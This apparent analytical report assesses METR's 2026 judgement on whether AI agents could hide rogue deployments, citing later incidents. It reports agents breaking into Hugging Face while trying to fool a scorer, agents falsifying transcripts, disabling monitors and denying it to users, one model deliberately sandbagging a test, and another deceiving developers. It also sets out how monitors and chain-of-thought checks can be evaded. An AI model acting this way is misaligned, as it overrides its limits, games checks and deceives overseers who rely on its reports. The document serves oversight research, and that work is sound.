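2. In early 2026, agents did well where they could check their progress cheaply, but badly at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent, which many of these steps require.
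3. Agents had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a company could read their plans.
4. In every incident that METR catalogued, the agent left evidence that routine monitoring could have caught.

Therefore, agents of that time could not have kept a large rogue deployment hidden or running against a determined company.

This argument is about likelihood, since an agent might get lucky or a company might investigate badly. It rests mainly on the agents' weakness at strategy and stealth. Their written reasoning and the traces they left also matter, because an investigator can find evidence there.

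### A long series of steps

According to 80,000 Hours, keeping a rogue deployment going for weeks would take much more than starting a small one. The agent would have to work out what was monitoring it, keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, keep its login credentials valid, and run backup copies that communicated without leaving suspicious traces. Its activity could also show up in billing records and network monitoring. If the company grew suspicious, the transcripts, credentials and cloud records would all have to fit the same innocent explanation.

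Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses what Claude Mythos Preview might do if it were misaligned, adds two obstacles to a rogue deployment. The chips that run AI models are so valuable that many employees might notice and investigate unexplained use of them. A deployment that ran for months would also have to get past safeguards added after it started. Even so, Anthropic rates both its monitoring and its staff's attention to computing power as only weak protection against a lasting rogue deployment, and notes that a single successful launch could have serious consequences.

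The length of the series matters because each added step is another chance to make a mistake. As an invented example, suppose a plan has 50 steps and any mistake exposes it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the plan in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in about 60%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and some would go unnoticed, but the example shows how a modest gain in reliability could remove most of the protection that a long plan provides. This is one reason to consider METR's reassurance together with its warning about the coming months.

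### Good at checkable work, bad at stealth

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* shows what agents can do when progress is easy to check. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biological data toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, without seeing the original source. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The original code may have been in the model's training data, because the program is open source. But AI models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others that they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation is probably not the main explanation.

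In such a task, an agent can try something, compare the result with the original program's output and correct any differences, thousands of times if necessary. METR calls this hill-climbing. In a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, METR wrote that agents seemed much weaker where hill-climbing was difficult or risky, and often made critical errors of judgement that competent people would probably have avoided. Hiding from an investigator is an extreme case, because the agent gets no score for how suspicious it looks and a failed attempt may alert the company.

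Agents also did badly at open-ended work unrelated to stealth. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Another organisation, Andon Labs, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. The shop is the more telling example, because plenty of people would also fail to make money in four days, but few human managers would make those mistakes.

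METR had more direct evidence about stealth. According to passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, agents disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, gave incoherent justifications, and attracted a monitor's attention by how they checked on their own sabotage. They were also bad at judging plans. METR collected 32 strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at identifying which ones were. With only 32 strategies, luck could move a score by about three in either direction, so the test may have missed a slight ability. But an agent that can barely recognise a good plan will presumably find it even harder to come up with one.

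Part of this weakness may come from a lack of information. Anthropic writes that most of its agents are not told what monitoring is in place and are generally bad at guessing it. An agent that came across an accurate description of the monitoring might do better without being any more intelligent.

The companies' own tests also suggest that the danger was limited. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that Anthropic uses, a model has to do an ordinary task while carrying out a second one without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic also told it to attempt only the secret tasks it was confident of hiding. With the most effective wording of this instruction, it chose a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time. But the same wording made its attempts less successful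 on a second set of tests, so Anthropic doubts that it can reliably pick a good opportunity. Neither Mythos Preview nor any other recent Claude model could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation with an AI investigator trying to extract it.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro shared this weakness with Anthropic's models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published a few months before METR's study, reports that the model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 challenges that tested situational awareness, meaning its understanding of its own circumstances. Google argues that a model would need basic situational awareness, and stealth at the level of the best humans, to cause severe harm through sabotage. It says research into such tests is at an early stage and has not set a score that would count as an unacceptable risk.

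### Plans that the company can read

According to METR, the most advanced models in early 2026 could not work out a complicated plan without writing down their reasoning. Technical information from the companies showed that none of their most capable models could carry out a long sequence of reasoning steps without a chain of thought. A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before it produces the next piece of text, so it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. METR also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning could be.

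A model's written reasoning is often incomplete and can leave out an unflattering motive. Anthropic therefore relies only on the claim that a model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic it never mentions. An agent might delete a file without writing why, but it would find it much harder to run a hidden group of machines for a month without writing something about them.

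A model could get around this by hiding a second meaning in innocent sentences. Anthropic tested for this by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which should destroy any hidden meaning that depends on exact wording. The model did just as well, though the result may not apply to other kinds of work. Anthropic also made a technical error that let the programs scoring the model see its chain of thought in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to keep awkward thoughts out of its written reasoning, and the company doesn't know whether it had a significant effect. The models still depended on written reasoning for hard problems, but the error makes it less certain that the text would reveal a harmful plan.

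METR's researcher inside Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but models of the time could not reliably exploit them. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent's chain of thought serves as its notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that the models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, although a person had done so with modest effort.

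### The traces that agents left

No agent in METR's catalogue effectively erased its traces. METR also judged that protecting even a minimal rogue deployment against a high-priority shutdown was "well beyond the agents' observed capabilities".

Anthropic's automated review of staff use caught several of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. These detections are better support than a demonstration that someone could have found the evidence after learning where to look. They are still weak support for expecting to catch an agent that tries hard to avoid leaving evidence, because the agents in these incidents mostly did not try hard to do so.

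### What the conclusion leaves open

METR's judgement covers only large deployments and determined companies in early 2026, so it does not mean that a small rogue deployment would be harmless or that a company would start an investigation in time.

David Rein, the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring, thought that a misaligned Claude would have to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. Before then, it might plant security flaws that would make later sabotage easier, though Anthropic could probably find and fix most of them.

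Other damage is harder to reverse. Anthropic gives the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, as an example of a fast attack that could be very damaging. A company that shut down a small deployment after two days could not recall a copy that had already left its systems. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would probably struggle to keep itself running outside the company, and that the risk of major or irreversible harm from this seems low compared with most of the other risks it considered. This is somewhat reassuring about Mythos Preview, but it is separate from METR's argument about whether a rogue deployment could stay hidden or survive.

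### Does the judgement depend on incompetence?

METR found agents willing to cheat and deceive, and judged the danger limited largely because they would do it too badly to sustain a large operation. Secure AI Now argues that the difference between cheating to finish a task and subverting human oversight is one of capability, and that capability is growing rapidly.

METR would accept much of this, since it expected the limit to weaken within months. Relying on incompetence also has an advantage, because outsiders can test what a model can do more easily than they can establish what it would want to do. But this kind of safety argument stops holding when the models improve. 80,000 Hours notes that companies badly want agents that can form strategic plans, notice when these are failing and adjust them. Those skills would make an agent a better employee and also better at hiding. By autumn 2026,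 METR's Ajeya Cotra thought a covert, lasting rogue deployment might already be possible, as she said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

But Secure AI Now's description leaves out motive. An agent that is only trying to finish its task would have no reason to keep secret machines running afterwards, even if it were more capable.

Anthropic's own safety case uses both kinds of evidence. Anthropic (2025) claimed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was unreliable on very complex tasks, was weak at deception on such tasks, and lacked consistent dangerous goals. The company's assessment of Mythos Preview still relies on the model's limited stealth and reliability and on the absence of such goals. But Anthropic now accepts that, given enough computing power, no monitoring, and the chance to retry after failing, the model may be able to perform every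 task in the scenarios that worry the company. If the model tried to carry out such a scenario, the main obstacle would therefore be the need to succeed in secret and without repeated attempts.

### What about the activity that nobody reviewed?

Routine monitoring could have caught every incident in METR's catalogue, but only where a company applied it. Anthropic says its main automated monitoring covered most, but not all, of its staff's use of agents.

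A company can catch a large operation without reviewing everything, because it involves many suspicious actions. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each action, the chance of it missing all of 30 actions would be about 4%. An agent that happened to work mostly where nobody was looking would be much more likely to go undetected.

Unreviewed activity may also be on record. Anthropic logs all its reinforcement learning runs and most of its test runs, so staff can review them later unless something has tampered with the logs. This supports METR's conclusion as METR worded it, since an active investigation would involve reading old records. The logs help much less against a small deployment that gives nobody a reason to investigate.

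The reviewers are usually AI models too, often made by the same company as the agent. According to Secure AI Now, METR raised the possibility of monitors colluding with the agents they watch. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Mythos Preview. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that AI models had already scored, and saw no sign that the scorers had deliberately covered anything up. The company also ran a few tests in which a misaligned monitor might have overlooked bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It found nothing concerning, but admits that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

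### Could there have been worse incidents?

METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported worse incidents, so the catalogue is weak evidence that agents could not hide a large deployment.

But METR based its judgement on tests as well as the catalogue. The tests provided some of the evidence that agents were bad at stealth and strategy, and a company's failure to report an incident would not change their results. A large deployment could have gone undetected only if some agent was much better at hiding in real use than in tests.

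This could happen through sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model with hidden aims might want its developers to think it was bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to a test of AI research and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Anthropic was also surprised that the older Opus 4.6 outperformed Mythos Preview on the password test.

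Anthropic still thinks that sandbagging probably did not distort its results. Mythos Preview did slightly better than its predecessors on the secret-task tests, as expected of a more capable model, and faking such a plausible improvement would have required careful calibration. Anthropic would also expect to see some sign of that planning in the model's written reasoning. This assumes that the models cannot plan without writing, so confidence in the test results, like the prospects for monitoring, depends partly on the models' reasoning being readable.

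The tests also do not closely match the tasks that a real rogue deployment would involve. Anthropic had to put the secret task in the model's instructions, which may make the secret harder to avoid mentioning than if the aim were the model's own. Both the password and secret-task tests could therefore make a model look worse at concealment than it would be in practice.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, a broad search for bad behaviour, missed the problem, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred. An audit can find only what a model does during the audit, so monitoring offers a chance to catch what happens at other times, provided that it covers the work in question.

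## Has the warning that the risk would grow been borne out?

METR warned in May 2026 that rogue deployments would probably become harder to find and stop within months. A successful one might stay hidden, so the lack of a known case proves little. It is easier to check whether agents overreach more seriously, conceal it better, and have become harder to monitor, each of which would make a rogue deployment more likely to succeed. By December 2026 there was strong evidence of more serious overreach, and good evidence from tests that newer models were harder to monitor. The evidence on concealment was mixed. Agents had tampered with records and monitors in ways METR had not found in the spring, but people could still work out what they had done.

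### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

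The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specific security flaw and retrieve a flag. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started leaving messages for the others. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board, and by 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

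The agents soon worked out what the flags were, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so an agent could have got full marks just by submitting its flag.

The attack grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, which seems to have mattered more to them than finding solutions. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and they then obtained private database records and code. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical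 and outside their task, but they thought it would help with the cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

In the best-documented incidents in METR's May catalogue, a single agent overstepped while doing its own task. In this case, agents divided up the work, and one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A model that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, although agents with nothing left to lose were the easiest to recruit. The agents still shared the aim of getting tasks marked as done, and Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent seeking power for its own sake.

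The circumstances were unusual. About 95% of the attackers came from a single research model that OpenAI called highly persistent and had not intended to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters against hacking OpenAI had turned off for the test. The test also combined thousands of parallel agents, permission to hack something and a goal that many of them could not reach, which an ordinary office task would not do. But other companies reported similar incidents after July, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), and AISI had one during its own testing.

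It is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment in METR's sense. OpenAI had launched the agents and supplied most of their computing power, although the agents also took over a machine that another company's customer was renting. But nobody had permitted the joint project they pursued for several days.

The attack is also not a good test of whether agents could survive a determined shutdown. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July, and those that Wijk and colleagues quote resisted little. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked. However, OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own systems over the following days, which the investigators did not examine.

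### More serious, but not clearly more frequent

AISI tested whether a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, would do something similar. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes simulated hacking tasks in which the model could also attack outside software projects that it had no permission to touch. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less.

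Every action in these tests was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block hacking. GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but went beyond them anyway. It went beyond them much less often when AISI stated that anything not listed was off limits. Part of the increase may therefore come from how loosely the model interprets its instructions, which users can reduce by stating limits explicitly.

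In everyday work, serious misbehaviour may even have become rarer. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol had been much worse than GPT-5.5. A model that is harder to monitor might also get fewer flags without behaving better. AISI's earlier tests found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. The evidence since May therefore supports METR's warning more strongly on how far agents will go than on how often they misbehave.

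### What agents have become able to do

METR's latest capability figures, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons doubled at this rate from METR's spring study to late November, they grew four- to fivefold over that period.

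The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

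The companies' own work shows similar progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In another study, covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of this acceleration to AI itself. If that continues, companies may have less time to prepare after the next such warning.

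Hacking is probably the most important ability for a rogue deployment, because an agent might need it to get and keep access. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

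Haigh's caveat concerns the same gap that METR relied on in May, when agents were good at checkable work but bad at strategy, stealth and judgement. The gap had not closed by November. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The July attackers had the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. They could break into a company's servers but never found out that nobody was checking their transcripts.

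Working in groups may partly make up for agents' poor judgement. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. One agent's mistake did not end the project, because others could carry on. But agents in a group also have to communicate, and the July agents left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read.

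### Have agents become better at hiding?

No agent in METR's May catalogue had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence in its transcript. Agents have since gone a little further in both respects.

The agents in the July attack wanted to falsify their transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering. The investigators found false records of actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the successful cases they found were small and easy to spot. In one, the false result was the word "SPOOFTEST". Agents that wanted to remove something already in their transcripts do not appear to have succeeded by 13 July.

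When the agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they always wrote about tricking the automated scorer and never about deceiving people. They also showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, so the investigators could read their plans in plain language. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents overlooked this option. It may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models never learned to guard against a scorer reading it.

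The investigators may have missed more skilful tampering, since it could be undetectable by design. They think this unlikely, because they would then expect to see some cases of middling severity between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. A more practical problem was that they had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

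AISI saw deception aimed more directly at individual people in its own tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to persuade a human developer to add the code to a project. It then told people that this was an innocent mistake. AISI was testing the model's hacking abilities, which partly explains the malicious code, but the model lied to real people who were not part of the test.

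In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents, while doing ordinary programming, had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misconduct. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was collecting feedback from a workplace chat service, and a researcher had told it not to post any messages there. It took this as a reason to suppress alerts to OpenAI's security team. A second agent working under it had at first warned against this, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The monitor continued to record its findings, but no person received the alerts. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

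In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a program from another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. It passed the work to a third agent with a vaguer version of this rule, which both then read as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked the Astra agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

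OpenAI does not know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or have some tendency to evade it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation. The suppressed alerts fit the benign explanation fairly well. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended towards "interpreting user instructions too permissively", as Transformer reported in the summer, and the agent had an instruction that it could interpret loosely. The false denial is harder to excuse, because the user had asked a plain question and the agent had taken part in the decision.

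Neither agent needed much skill to do this. OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically, and the company did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent started new work with monitoring turned off. It has since updated the system that reviews its coding agents so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring. METR's October test of OpenAI's monitoring found further weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected safeguards in use, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

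David Rein, the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, still thought in October that agents were relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. The known cases support this. The July agents wrote down their plans, and the GPT-6 Astra agent told a lie that anyone could disprove by looking at the program. But companies leave most of the reviewing to AI monitors, and an agent that turns off a monitor or its alerts makes it less likely that a person will look.

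OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, reportedly because internal tests showed more deception than in earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Companies therefore cannot count on each new model being more honest than the last, although more frequent deception is not necessarily more successful, and OpenAI's tests evidently caught some of it.

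### Harder to monitor

The clearest support for METR's warning comes from AISI. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI predicted in May that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. On 2 December it published tests of newer models. The results indicated that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The figures below come from a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

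AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before.

This weakens one of the main reasons for METR's May judgement, that agents had to write out their reasoning to do anything complicated. Running hidden machines for weeks would still be much harder than forty minutes of school mathematics, because it would involve new obstacles and a great deal of information to keep track of. Mathematics may also be unusually easy for models to do without writing out their reasoning, so the result should not be taken as the length of a secret plan that GPT-6 Astra could make.

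Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave particular content out, recent ones did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's own tests, with reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% of the time, but GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express. Both organisations tested what models can do on request, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out without being told to.

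In another AISI experiment, models had to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, reached 32%.

The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so customers would presumably see more refusals. But the higher figure is the relevant one for a model whose goal is to escape, since such a model would not refuse. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which is more encouraging because a large rogue deployment would need many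 such actions, though a small one might need only a few simple ones.

Models also seem to notice more often that someone may be watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It also affects METR's argument, which relied partly on tests to show that agents were bad at stealth.

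Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledge that their newer models are harder to monitor, so the finding does not depend on AISI's methods alone. According to 凤凰网, METR has found no evidence of agents successfully tampering with their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

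### A success for oversight, or the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's May study and the July investigation, is pessimistic. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", and stresses that this is a personal opinion. Cotra worries that later agents may hide their misconduct better, so that the next serious incident leaves no clear warning. The July agents were easy to understand afterwards because they wrote openly about what they were doing. A more careful group might have used fewer messages and kept its aims out of its reasoning.

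The more optimistic view is that people found the misconduct, stopped it and made it public. Hugging Face cut off the attackers about two days after they first got into its servers. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, which covered over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board. It also reported the October cases, even though neither had harmed anyone outside the company. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that US companies have disclosed such incidents without a general legal requirement to do so. But disclosure has not always been prompt. OpenAI apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for how it had handled agents that accessed government websites without permission, and acknowledged it should have told the government sooner.

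Detection was also slower than this view suggests. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June and were already leaving one another messages there. OpenAI began a security investigation only after their activity caused an outage on 4 July. It dealt with the flaw that had given them access, replaced the system and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next day, new agents had found ways to communicate again.

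Both views can be right, because one is about past incidents and the other is about future ones. Cotra's view depends on agents learning to conceal more, which is the part of METR's warning with the least evidence. But the optimistic view gives little assurance about the next incident. The July investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because they had the agents' chains of thought, and AISI's December tests suggest that companies will be less able to rely on this evidence.

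## How far can outsiders rely on such a report, and what should follow?

Nobody outside METR and the four companies can repeat the May study, because the internal models and much of the evidence were private, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR could work only on terms the companies accepted, which probably makes the study more likely to understate the danger than overstate it.

### How the terms could bias the findings

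According to Secure AI Now, the companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without any public record that they had joined. They could redact the appendices about themselves, but they could not approve or block the report.

Because taking part was voluntary, a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline. The study covers four leading US developers but not Elon Musk's xAI or any developer in China. If companies with better safeguards are more willing to take part, the study makes the industry look safer than it is.

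The right to leave quietly could have the same effect later. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had left before publication. The report would have covered the other four, and readers would not have known that two had left. There is no evidence that any company did this, but if one had, these terms might have kept it hidden.

Because a company can withdraw, an evaluator also has a reason to soften its criticism, especially if it hopes to work with that company again. In a footnote to their account of the July attack on Hugging Face, METR's researchers acknowledged that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

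METR does criticise these companies in public, though. Earlier in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

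Redactions affect readers more than METR, which could read the material before the companies removed it. Some are reasonable, since a full description of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it. But a company will presumably remove embarrassing details more readily than flattering ones, so the published appendices may portray the companies somewhat more favorably than the originals did.

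METR also had to take the companies' word for some things. Its case that monitoring would work rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements was wrong, legible reasoning would be a poorer guide to what that company's model was doing, and METR's case would be weaker.

Other biases push towards overstating the risk. METR picked the most interesting cases of cheating from its own tests, and its mission is to assess catastrophic risks. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of such evaluators because of their perceived ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters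 generally favour slowing AI development. These biases are a reason to look closely at METR's judgement that a small rogue deployment was "plausible". They cast less doubt on the incidents themselves, since more than half came from documents the developers had published.

Missing information matters most for METR's conclusion that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment. To reach it, METR had to rule out exceptions, and a company could have kept one to itself. The finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment needed only some good examples, which hold regardless of what the companies left out. The conclusion about large deployments also applies only to the four companies that took part.

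### What the access was worth

Incidents that the companies shared in private were only a small part of the catalogue, two of the 44.

METR's access mattered much more for its argument about what agents could not do. METR used technical information that companies do not publish to argue that the models needed to write out their reasoning. It could also read the raw reasoning of unreleased models and test one company's monitoring from the inside. An evaluator without this access would have had to test older models and guess at the safeguards, and could hardly have set an upper limit on the danger.

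Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's. But the attack supports the argument, since most of the agents involved came from a model OpenAI had not intended to release.

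The May report therefore deserves more trust than a company's account of itself or an outside test of a finished product. But its upper limit is still an expert opinion that readers can only partly check.

### Deeper access, but less to check

METR's two later investigations gave it more detail about a single company, but on stricter terms. For the Hugging Face investigation in the summer, OpenAI limited the investigators to the week of the attack and let them read the agents' logs only in its offices, according to The Indian Express. They first came for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. Ajeya Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how complex the agents' organisation had been.

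Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important part of the incident, when the agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI published its own, less detailed report on the full two months of the incident. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted what the investigators could see. Limiting an investigation's scope can do more harm than redacting its report, because the evaluator never sees the excluded evidence and cannot allow for it.

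For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wanted to find out how fast the company's models were improving and how much of this was due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists what METR could use, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

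In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything in the report. METR could still tell readers what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge whether the final view was any better founded than the earlier ones.

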